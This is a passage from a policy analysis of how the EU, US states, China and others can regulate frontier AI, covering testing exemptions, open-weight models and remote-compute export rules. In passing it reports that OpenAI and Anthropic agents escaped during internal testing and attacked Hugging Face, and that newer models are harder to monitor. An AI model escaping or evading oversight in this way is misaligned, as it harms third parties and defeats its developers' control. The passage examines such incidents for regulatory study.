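The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, three weeks after it got its powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes these as general questions about how providers were complying. The requests about the incidents became public in October. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that both companies had already volunteered documents, which the AI Office judged insufficient.

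By late November, according to Uuk, the Commission was asking for more information about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. On December 4, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Commission would confirm only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

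About five months after the attack on Hugging Face, the AI Office had sent letters and read the answers. That pace is reasonable for a regulator with new powers and a small staff, but it would be far too slow for an ongoing incident.

### Two readings of the testing exemption

The investigations may fail because Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on AI systems and models before a company places them on the market or puts them into service. OpenAI's agents were taking an internal test when they escaped. According to OpenAI's technical report, quoted in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026), an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the incident".

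On the narrow reading, the Act does not cover the incident. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026). He thinks it is "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent's escape as the company putting it into service. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also supports his view, since it leaves out models used for research or prototyping before release. Küsters adds that the duty to report serious incidents applies to providers of models on the market, and concludes that the most consequential AI security incident so far probably fell outside the reporting rules.

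The Commission prefers a broader reading, based on effects. An unnamed official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and "has an impact on the EU market". Hugging Face has customers in the EU, and the Commission likens the case to a virus escaping from a laboratory. This reading makes sense as policy, since laboratories are left alone because the effects of their work stay inside, but it is less clearly supported by the text. One exception in Article 2(8) might help: "Testing in real world conditions shall not be covered by that exclusion." But that seems to mean trials that a company deliberately runs outside the laboratory. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny*, an article about medical AI, suggests that even a system installed in a hospital may still count as being in development if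 the developer is only running technical checks.

The Commission could also argue that a model's duties begin long before its release. Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025) explains that the Commission counts a model's lifecycle from its large pretraining run. The code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, asks them to assess systemic risks during development. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This argument is strongest for a model that the company later sells, and weak for one that it never releases.

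A third argument is that the EU AI Act may cover models that companies use in-house. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, starts from the Act's definition of putting a system into service, which includes supplying it for the company's "own use in the Union". The preamble treats a general-purpose model as on the market once its provider builds it into a system that is in service. A developer whose staff work with an unreleased model could therefore owe the full set of duties for it. Article 2(6) exempts only models that a company develops and uses "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Pistillo reads this exemption narrowly, since a company that uses a model to build better products has another purpose.

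If Pistillo is right, the Act covers much of the internal use that worries people most, including AI that helps build its successor. But the phrase "in the Union" limits the argument, because a model that engineers use only in San Francisco is not obviously in use in Europe. The preamble also excludes models used for purely internal processes if they are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. Weil's *Are you a GPAI model provider* gives companies the same general advice about purely internal use.

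The narrow reading fits the wording of the Act better for OpenAI's unreleased model, though the broad reading fits the Act's purpose. Anthropic's case may be easier for the Commission, because the exemption for testing before release would not apply under any reading if Opus 4.7 or Mythos 5 was already on sale in Europe when it escaped. The Act may also apply to OpenAI's incident because of what it involved besides the research model. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue that OpenAI's incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. OpenAI did tell the AI Office about its incident. The companies can challenge any Commission fine in the EU's courts, which will probably take years to decide.

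Even a complete victory for the Commission would do little about the worst risks. According to a Commission official, the Act would start to apply after a model had escaped and affected Europe. That would be too late to prevent irreversible harm, and until then a company that built an uncontrollable superintelligence entirely in-house would have broken no European rule.

### California can enforce what Europe can only demand

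None of these difficulties arises in California, where OpenAI has its headquarters. The state sued the company on November 16, 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, November 2026). According to Bot Mutiny, a legal non-profit had already sued under California's computer crime law, and OpenAI calls that case completely without merit. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, has demanded documents from both companies.

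A California judge can order OpenAI to hand over records or change its practices, and can punish managers who refuse. The suit also doesn't depend on whether the model was on the market, because California's claim is about the harm and the lack of care, which have been grounds for lawsuits for centuries.

A developer's home state is a weak safeguard for other countries because it may not care much about harm elsewhere. Bot Mutiny's list of incidents involving OpenAI's agents includes one at a Medicare portal in Australia. Australia has strong reason to act on such an incident, but its power over a company in San Francisco is limited, and California, which has that power, has less reason to put its lawyers to work for Australian patients. A home state would have much less reason to act if the developer were a national champion that its government wanted to protect.

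California's SB 53 and the similar laws in New York and Illinois extend this home advantage. All three target the same few large developers, but they connect them to the state in different ways. SB 53 relies on its compute threshold, regardless of where a developer is based or where it trained the model. New York's RAISE Act applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. It also requires large developers to register, which will give officials a list of the companies they expect to hear from, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 will require large frontier developers to pay for independent audits every year from 2028, the first state law to do so, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

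American states have some freedom to make rules that affect conduct outside their borders. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California law that bans the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although nearly all of those pigs live in other states. The three frontier laws work the same way, and they cover most of the world's frontier development because the leading American developers all do business in these states. But Congress could replace all three with a weaker federal law.

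These laws' reach over Chinese developers is mostly theoretical. Alibaba earns far more than $500 million a year, so if it trained a model above the threshold in California's SB 53, the law would apply to it as a large developer. A California court might be able to collect a penalty from the company's American offices. But California officials cannot inspect a training run in Hangzhou, and the maximum penalty of $1 million per violation would be too small to matter to Alibaba.

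### Clearview AI and the fines nobody has collected

European regulators have already tried to enforce privacy law against a technology company that had no assets in Europe. Clearview AI, based in New York, copied billions of photographs of faces from the internet and sold police forces a tool for searching them. Several European data protection authorities found that this broke the law because the photographs included their residents.

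| Authority | Year | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2022 | €20 million |
| Greece | 2022 | €20 million |
| France | 2022 | €20 million, plus €5.2 million in 2023 for ignoring the order |
| Netherlands | 2024 | €30.5 million, with up to €5.1 million more for continued breaches |
| United Kingdom | 2022 | £7.5 million |

The fines from the four EU countries total about €96 million, before any further Dutch penalties. None of the authorities had announced collecting any of it by October 2025, when the privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers in Austria. Clearview's lawyer had called the Dutch decision unenforceable because the company had no office or customers in the EU. He was probably right in practice, since American courts do not normally collect other countries' fines. In response, the Dutch authority began examining whether it could hold the directors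 personally liable, which might at least make them careful about where they travel.

The British case shows how long it can take just to establish that a law applies. Clearview appealed, and in 2023 a tribunal cancelled the fine because the company's clients were foreign police forces. A higher tribunal reversed that decision in October 2025, more than three years after the fine, and sent the case back.

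Clearview did give way in Illinois, because it could not ignore the courts there. In 2022 it settled a lawsuit under the state's biometric privacy law by agreeing to stop selling its database to most private companies across the United States. In 2025 a federal judge in Chicago approved another settlement, which gave the people in the photographs a 23% stake in the company, worth less at the time than the European fines.

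A government can still restrict a foreign company's AI service within its own territory. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered a block on the chatbot of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, after the company replied that European law did not apply to it. The order kept the app from many Italians but did not affect the models DeepSeek trained in China.

### The Brussels effect

Supporters of national regulation can answer that Clearview is a bad guide to frontier AI because the large developers want European customers. Once these developers have adapted a product to strict European rules, they may find it cheaper to sell the same version everywhere. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect in 2012. Thierer objects to it, but its supporters see it as a way to get global rules without a global treaty.

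The theory works best when it is hard to sell different versions of a product in different markets. If European rules make a developer train a model more carefully, everyone who uses that model benefits, because hardly any developer would pay for a second training run to produce a less careful version. The effects of release rules are much easier to confine to Europe, because a company can launch in America first, switch a feature off in Europe, or stay out of Europe altogether. Weil advises American providers that want to remain outside the AI Act to ban use of the model in the EU in their contracts. Meta's licence for Llama 4 similarly withholds rights to the model from people and companies based in the EU.

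There is some evidence for the effect. Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all signed the EU's voluntary code of practice. The EU had wanted access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months when the company agreed to share it in June 2026, according to The Next Web. The AI Office did not yet have the power to compel anyone. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, also requires large foreign providers to appoint a local representative.

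The EU's AI Act can also affect companies abroad through contracts. Okoro and Radeljić studied its effects on organisations in South Africa, Nigeria, Kenya and Egypt. European clients may ask suppliers for proof of testing, human oversight and security even when the Act doesn't apply to those suppliers. An African bank or software company might then have to meet European standards to keep the business. Okoro and Radeljić used scenarios and documents and did not count how many companies have changed anything. They also warn that EU rules don't affect every foreign market in the same way.

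Meta, which has a large advertising business in Europe, had not signed the code when Christoph wrote in May 2026. It evidently expected to accept the extra scrutiny that the Commission promises for companies that don't sign. If a company with so much to lose in Europe can decline, the European market has less influence over companies than the theory suggests.

The EU has also delayed its main rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or scores borrowers. They were due to apply from August 2026, but Gardhouse and colleagues report that a new law has put them off until December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. This was partly because the technical standards that companies need were not ready. The delay does not affect the rules for general-purpose models, so it is evidence against the Brussels effect mainly for ordinary commercial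 AI. But companies elsewhere have less reason to adopt European rules early if the EU may postpone them.

Other governments can use their markets as leverage too. After the EU fined Google $1 billion under its digital competition rules in July 2026, Trump threatened "substantial" tariffs, The Next Web reports. Before imposing a large fine on OpenAI or Anthropic, the Commission must now consider what tariffs might cost European carmakers. Withdrawing a leading model would also hurt the European businesses that rely on it.

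For AGI, a bigger problem is that the prize could outweigh the penalties. Suppose a developer has a turnover of €40 billion, a fifth of it from the EU. The largest fine would be €1.2 billion, and losing the European market for a year would cost €8 billion in sales. If skipping a safety measure raised the developer's chance of winning a €200 billion prize by five percentage points, that would be worth €10 billion, more than both penalties combined. These numbers are invented, but several companies and governments believe the real prize is far larger. A developer that planned to use AGI itself, or to hand it to an army, might not need European customers.

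## Open-weight models after release

Once a model's weights (its trained parameters) are public, even a developer that wants to obey every regulator can do little about the model. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model on their own computer without contacting the developer. The developer therefore can't see requests or answers, suspend abusive users, or fix faults in other people's copies. People who have the weights can also remove the model's built-in safeguards.

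*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) says open-weight models have "no undo button". Deleting the original weights doesn't remove the copies, which work just as well. In 2023 Meta offered its first Llama model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had put the weights on a file-sharing network. Meta sent takedown requests to websites, but copies kept circulating.

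Licences give developers little control over open-weight models after release. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes even though the licence forbade it. To enforce the licence, Meta would have to learn of the use and then find a court able to stop it. Even learning of the use is difficult because there are so many variants. Gomes (2026) reports in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that by 2025 Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models and users were increasingly uploading their own adaptations.

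### One model's path through the AI Act

Suppose a Chinese company trains a language model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP and publishes the weights on Hugging Face under a free licence. A software firm in Porto adapts the model to rank job applications, and a Belgian retailer uses the firm's program to decide whom to interview.

The AI Act applies to the Chinese company as soon as Europeans can download the model, because that counts as placing it on the market, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Every provider of a general-purpose model must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Most must also keep technical documentation for the authorities, give documentation to firms that build on the model, and appoint a representative if they are based outside the EU. The open-source exemption frees the Chinese company from these last three duties.

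To qualify for the AI Act's open-source exemption, a company must let anyone use, modify and redistribute the model, and must publish its weights, its architecture and information on how to use it. It also can't make money from the licence. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* explains that a company loses the exemption if it charges businesses for commercial use, or if it collects personal data in return for access, unless that data is used only for security. The exemption doesn't require a company to release its training data, which helps open developers. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at 16 notable open releases, and none included the information about data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires.

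The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. If the Chinese company had used 6 × 10^25 FLOP, ten times as much, the Act would presume that the model posed such a risk. The company would then have all the duties of a closed developer, and would have to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it would.

Some of these duties fit open models badly. The company would have to protect the weights from theft even though it was giving them away, and report serious incidents even though it couldn't see how anyone was using the model. According to Özcan and colleagues, the EU's code of practice acknowledges that misuse is hard to monitor after release, and encourages open developers to concentrate on safeguards and documentation beforehand. If the Commission designates a model below the threshold as a systemic risk only after the weights are released,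 the most important duties will apply too late.

It is doubtful that a hosting site such as Hugging Face has any duties under the AI Act for the weights it stores. Hugging Face is not the model's provider, because it didn't develop the model or publish it under its own name. It might be a distributor. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) describes a distributor as a business that supplies AI systems in the EU without developing or importing them, and gives platforms that sell other companies' AI products as an example. But that definition covers complete systems, and a set of weights is only a model. The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosts to deal with reports of illegal content, but somebody would first have to establish that the weights were illegal. If the Commission ordered the developer to withdraw the model, the site would probably delete its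 own copy, but it could not delete copies held by others.

The Porto firm becomes the provider of a new model only if its changes take more than a third of the computation used for the original, which here means more than 2 × 10^24 FLOP. A firm that adapts a model to one task might use 10^20 FLOP, a 20,000th of that. If the Chinese company had never disclosed how much computation it used, the threshold would instead be a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other, according to Mondaq's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General Purpose AI Models*. The firm would still be far below either threshold. Even a firm that exceeded the threshold would usually have to document only its changes.

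The Commission set the threshold this high so that small companies could build on existing models without hiring lawyers. Gomes objects that the modifications with the greatest safety risks need hardly any computation, so the people who make them never count as providers. A test based on what someone changed would catch more of them, but it would be harder to apply than a count of operations, and a person who intends harm is unlikely to register under either test.

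The Porto firm does have duties as the provider of an AI system. The Act classes software that ranks job applicants as high-risk, even when the model inside it is open. The rules for such software are now due to apply in December 2027. The firm will then have to show that its program complies, although the Chinese company doesn't have to give it any technical documentation. The exemption therefore moves part of the burden from the model's developer to a smaller company that knows less about the model.

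The Belgian retailer is a deployer, meaning an organisation that uses an AI system in its work. If the software is high-risk, the retailer must follow the provider's instructions and have a person oversee it. Someone who downloads the model for personal use has no duties as a deployer. If that person uses it to defraud pensioners, ordinary criminal law applies, but the police have to build their case without records from the developer.

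### Italy's order against DeepSeek

DeepSeek published the weights of its latest model, R1, on January 20, 2025, under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. Ten days later, Italy's data protection authority acted against the company's chatbot. The app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, but anyone in Italy could still download R1 and run it.

This failure mattered less for the authority's purpose because its main worry was what DeepSeek did with Italians' data, and a copy of R1 on a computer in Milan doesn't send anything to China. Some personal data may still remain in the model itself. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) raises this problem about Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023. The ban applied to the service, and OpenAI got it lifted by adding disclosures, although data that the authority objected to may already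 have been embedded in the model.

If the authority had instead feared that R1 could help someone make a weapon, blocking the app would have achieved very little, because the people it most needed to stop would have had a reason to download the weights.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Open-weight models are still less capable than the best closed ones, and researchers usually measure the gap in time. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached each major open-weight model's score on a combined index of benchmarks. The research group Epoch AI does something similar with its own index, and a second index covers only cybersecurity. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs its own cybersecurity tests, described in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on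 Cyber?*. *How far behind are open models?* separates benchmarks with public questions from those with secret questions.

| Measure | How far open models trail |
|---|---|
| General benchmarks, December 3, 2026 (Raschka) | 93 days |
| General benchmarks, average for January to May 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| Cybersecurity, October 2026 (Epoch AI) | 6–7 months |
| Cybersecurity, mid-2026 (AISI) | 4–7 months |
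| Nine benchmarks with public questions | 4–6 months |
| Eight benchmarks with secret questions | 8–10 months |

The figures differ partly because they measure different abilities. A general index averages many skills, so a model can be close to the frontier overall but much further behind in one of them. The figures are also based on different Chinese models. Raschka's uses Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Epoch AI's cybersecurity figure uses Z.ai's GLM-5.3 (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, October 2026).

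Secret questions probably measure a model's ability more accurately than public ones. A developer can tune a model to public questions, either deliberately or because they have leaked into its training data, and this raises its score without making it equally good at new problems. The difference of about four months in the table suggests that public benchmarks overstate the ability of open models.

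The lag also depends on when it is measured. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, the model was 64 days behind. Nobody released a better open model in the next 29 days, so the lag grew to 93 days. Raschka counts only closed models that the public can use, and notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The gap between the models anyone can download and those the best laboratory has may therefore be longer than three months.

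A rule that applied only to closed developers would work for roughly as long as open models lag behind closed ones. Suppose a law froze closed models at their December 2026 level for a year and left open developers alone. If open models kept improving at their recent pace, they would catch up on general benchmarks in about three months. For the other nine months, the most capable models available to the public would be open ones, which nobody could withdraw. In cybersecurity, the freeze would work for about six months.

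The estimate of three months may be too short, because some open developers train their models on the answers of closed models and would have less to learn from during a freeze. But the ability would also spread to cheaper machines. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year or less. After that, a rule for data centres would fail to cover some users as well.

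### The open-source exemption in China's draft export controls

Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so the Chinese government has more power over their release than any other government. On October 16, 2026, it proposed export controls on 40 technologies, according to China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026). Of these, 23 are related to AI, including large language models. The government took comments until November 15 and planned to announce a final version afterwards.

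Under the draft, foreigners could keep using a controlled model through a website, an app or a programming interface, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), which cites an account affiliated with the state broadcaster. The controls would apply to transferring the technology abroad or installing it on foreign servers. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026) reports that the draft would exempt technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports.

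The exemption for published technology recognizes that a file can't be recalled from the internet. It does less for unpublished models. China Money Network reports that a registration requirement would take effect immediately, even for exports already under way. On October 22, while the rules were still a draft, the same state-affiliated account announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had completed registration for releasing models openly and licensing them abroad. If developers have to register before a release, Beijing will know about it in advance and can object before the model is public.

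So far the Chinese government has shown little sign of wanting to object to open-weight releases. China Money Network quotes Leonhard Xu, a consultant at Sinolytics in Berlin, as saying that in most cases an export control is not a ban. The commerce ministry listed preventing misuse among its aims, but no published part of the draft makes a safety test a condition of release. The policy could still change. *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reports that analysts quoted by the South China Morning Post in July were already warning that a regulatory shift might be imminent as Chinese models closed in on the frontier.

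If China stopped releasing its strongest models, other open-weight models would still be available. Raschka found that the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier. So as long as American companies kept publishing, open models' lag behind that frontier on general benchmarks would eventually rise from about three months to about six. It would grow much longer only if the US government also acted, and Mozilla notes that in the summer of 2026 the government "debated a ban and declined it".

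### Duties before release, and the case against them

The argument for imposing duties before release is that nobody can recall an open-weight model afterwards. A regulator can permit the release of a closed model, watch what happens and intervene, but it has to decide whether to allow open weights before they are published. Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered system in which a developer could publish a capable model only with credible evidence that its risks could be managed, and would otherwise withhold it or restrict access. They point out that one company can currently publish the kind of model that another considers too dangerous to release.

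Two recent models from the Chinese company Z.ai show how much depends on the developer. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking and sensitive biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI set it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of its successor, GLM-5.3, citing safety. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, thought this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly done so, *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports. Z.ai also said it had added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, but people who download the weights don't have to use those systems.

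The proposal's weak point is the evidence it relies on, because a test can't show that a model lacks a dangerous ability. For an open model, the tests would also have to cover the ways people might modify it after downloading it.

Gomes argues that restricting open weights may undermine the safety it is meant to protect. If people can't get a model openly, he expects some to use unauthorised tools, some to depend more heavily on foreign cloud companies, and some to turn to providers outside Western rules. In each case regulators would see less. He cites a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom suspected or knew that employees were using prohibited AI tools. The survey shows that people ignore bans on convenient products at work, but it is weaker evidence about what criminals or governments would do without open weights, because many of them might have no equally good substitute.

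His argument about power is stronger. The United States has about three quarters of the world's performance in large AI computing clusters and China has about 15%, so most countries can't train a frontier model and must either rent one or download one. Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026) recounts that in June 2026 the Trump administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's frontier models, and Fable 5 went offline worldwide for a time. The government later withdrew the controls, but European companies had learned that a foreign supplier could cut them off overnight. Nobody can cut off a model that runs on a company's own machines. Open-weight models can also be cheaper. The software company Lindy cut the cost of running its AI by about 95% when it replaced Claude with DeepSeek's V4.

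Mozilla's examples of uses for open models include speech models for the Māori language and a phone app that diagnoses diseased cassava plants offline. Such models are far too small to pose a systemic risk, so duties limited to the most capable models would not apply to them. The objection is therefore strong against a general restriction on open weights but much weaker against testing a few of the strongest models before release.

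Even that narrow duty would do little good unless it also applied in China. If only American and European developers had to test their models before publishing them, users who wanted the best open model would download a Chinese one, as many already do. The Commission has little power over a developer with no business in Europe, and European companies that rely on Chinese models would not want it to use that power.

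### Using the lag to strengthen defences

If a dangerous ability is going to spread, governments and companies can use the months before it does to prepare. Anthropic tried this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which it describes as the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own. Anthropic gave selected defenders access through Project Glasswing, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). In August, about four months after Mythos Preview, Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that can also build complete attacks. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also assessed GLM-5.3 and found it to be the most cyber-capable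 open-weight model.

A head start is useful only if defenders fix flaws as fast as they find them. Suppose they know of 10,000 flaws and can fix 1,500 a month. They would fix 9,750 if attackers took six and a half months to get a comparable model, but only 6,000 if attackers took four months, leaving 4,000 open.

Fixing a flaw can help attackers, because a published fix shows them where the flaw was. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) found in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* that GLM-5.3 could cheaply turn fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before the fixes reached users. Software companies therefore need to shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it, as well as find flaws sooner.

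The strategy suits cybersecurity because defenders can use the same model as attackers, and an update can reach millions of computers in days. It suits biology less well because a vaccine, better ventilation in public buildings or a system for screening orders of synthetic DNA takes years to put in place. A lag of a few months would help only countries that had started work on these defences long before. The lag would not help against an AI that nobody could control, unless someone had already found a defence.

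Governments could legally require developers to give defenders this head start by granting them access before a general release. Anthropic did this voluntarily, but a competitor in a hurry might not. Governments would probably also have to pay for some of the repairs, since volunteers maintain much of the software that critical systems rely on. They also have less time than before. AISI measured a cybersecurity lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and 4 to 7 months in its latest tests.

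## Cloud-hosted models and rented computing power

A developer that keeps its model on a server can still change it, refuse a customer or turn it off, unlike one that has published the model's weights. An order to that developer can therefore take effect everywhere at once. But the server may be in one country, belong to a company from another and serve people in a third, and each country can compel only some of the people involved.

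Using a model and training one also raise different problems. Most chatbot users rely on a model that runs on computers abroad. A developer may rent chips abroad to train a new model.

### Four states and what each can compel

Suppose a Brazilian uses a chatbot from a French developer, which runs its model in a Swedish data centre owned by an American cloud company. Suppose also that a Chinese developer trains a model in Malaysia on chips it rents from a Singaporean cloud company.

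| State | Using a hosted model | Training on rented chips |
|---|---|---|
| Where the data centre is | Sweden can search the building and seize or stop the machines | Malaysia can do the same |
| The cloud company's home | The United States can order the company to drop the developer or hand over records | Singapore can do the same |
| The developer's home | France can order the developer to change or withdraw the model | China can stop the project or take it over |
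| The user's home | Brazil can punish the user, block the service, and fine the developer if it has assets there | Nobody is using the model yet, so future users' states have almost no hold on it |

Sweden has the most direct power, but if officials cut the electricity, they would stop the chatbot and perhaps a hospital's records system in the next rack. France can order something more precise, such as a new safeguard, because the developer knows how the model works. Brazil has the weakest position, since users can get round a block with software that hides their location.

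American law lets prosecutors demand records from an American cloud company even when it stores them abroad. Handing over a European customer's data may break EU privacy law, so the company may be unable to obey both laws. A state may also not use the power it has. China, for example, could restrict foreigners' use of models that Chinese companies host, but its draft export controls don't cover access through websites or programming interfaces.

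Other states find it harder to influence training, because the developer has not placed anything on their markets and the training run may end before their officials hear of it. In the Malaysian example, the United States claims a say because the chips contain American technology, even though the building, the cloud company and the developer are all foreign.

### The American rule of November 2026

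The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but until recently the restrictions covered the chips and not their use. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, the Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that supplying computing capacity through the cloud was outside its controls. A Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia chips could therefore rent them abroad. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) mentions a *New York Times* report that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips in a Johor data centre for Alibaba.

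A rule in force since November 19, 2026 closes much of this gap. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that supplies "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, including China. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places, so a Chinese company cannot avoid it by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore.

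The rule covers the advanced processors that the United States already controlled, computers that contain them, and related software and technology, but not high-bandwidth memory sold separately. It still applies to a chip that has been built into a foreign server.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is roughly the number of trillions of operations it can perform each second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second at its peak, which gives

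990 × 16 ≈ 15,800

so the threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s. At the realistic speed of 4 × 10^14 operations a second per chip, that many could perform about 2.6 × 10^24 operations in 100 days. This is roughly a quarter of the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and 10^26 operations would take more than ten years. The American limit is therefore strict today. If algorithms keep improving sixfold a year, however, a developer just under it could match today's 10^26-operation models in a 100-day run by about the end of 2028.

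The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) explains that if a data centre starts supplying such customers above the limit after its chips arrive, its owner, its operator or whoever else makes the transfer needs a licence. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days from the effective date, until February 17, 2027, to get one or "face future export restrictions". The bureau will judge each application individually, so the rule is not a complete ban. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for an online shop.

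Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final customer is. BIS sees a higher than normal risk that someone in these countries will divert the chips. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that companies headquartered in the US are exempt if they file monthly reports.

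Operators can stay under the limit by dividing their business. The limit of 12 million units applies to one data centre or to several "linked" ones, which share resources and work together over a network. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider separating the computers that serve Chinese customers from the rest. A developer could then rent 700 H100s at each of ten unlinked sites. It could hardly train one large model across them, because the chips in a training run exchange data constantly and the sites would probably count as linked. But it could use them to run finished models for customers or generate training data, since each site can do that work alone.

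The rule's legal basis creates a second gap. The rule requires a licence to move a chip abroad or transfer it there, so it seems not to cover a Chinese company that rents chips inside the United States. American officials could at least inspect the data centre that houses those chips, which they cannot do in Johor.

The rule also restricts customers based on who they are, not on how dangerous their models are. An American company may rent any number of chips in Malaysia to train a model that nobody can control, while a Chinese hospital group may need a licence for harmless research. A coalition of states could use the same legal method for safety by making the licence depend on what the customer trains, but this would require someone to know what each customer is training.

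### What the rule may do to Chinese developers

Unnamed people familiar with the matter told The Business Times that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing power. Another source said the rule could delay Z.ai's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, until the first quarter of 2027 or later. These are secondhand accounts of the companies' private expectations, and a developer that wants Washington to relent has a reason to overstate the harm.

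The rule is also not the only cause of GLM-5.5's delay, which one source attributed partly to better American defences against distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers). OpenAI and Anthropic can defend against it because their models run on servers they control.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2, 2026) estimates the effect of a larger package of measures. If the United States enforced limits on remote access, stopped chip smuggling and withdrew licences to sell Nvidia's H200 chip to China, its lead over Chinese companies in computing power would be twelvefold in 2027 instead of sixfold. If American capacity stayed the same, the Chinese companies would have half the computing power they would otherwise have. An efficiency gain of sixfold a year would make up for that loss in four to five months. The real delay might be longer, because having less computing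 power would also limit how many experiments the companies could run.

Even a few months' delay would help defenders prepare for the spread of a dangerous ability, but the rule is a weak way to prevent that spread.

### Identifying customers and reporting their work

A government that wanted to control dangerous training, whoever was doing it, would need to know who was renting large numbers of chips. The usual proposal is modeled on banking rules, which require banks to verify a customer's identity before opening an account and to report suspicious payments.

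In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed identity checks and reporting rules for American cloud companies. Before opening an account for a foreign customer, a company would collect the customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and internet addresses. If the customer was a business, the company would also find out who really owned it. If a foreign customer's work could produce a large AI model useful for cyberattacks, the company would have 15 days to report it, with details such as the estimated number of operations and the dates of the training run. The department could then restrict or forbid certain accounts.

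The proposal had not taken effect when President Biden left office. Trump revoked the order behind the reporting duty on the first day of his second term, but the identification duty rests on an order he had signed in January 2021. The narrower rule of November 2026 requires data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control, but doesn't require them to describe every large training run to the government.

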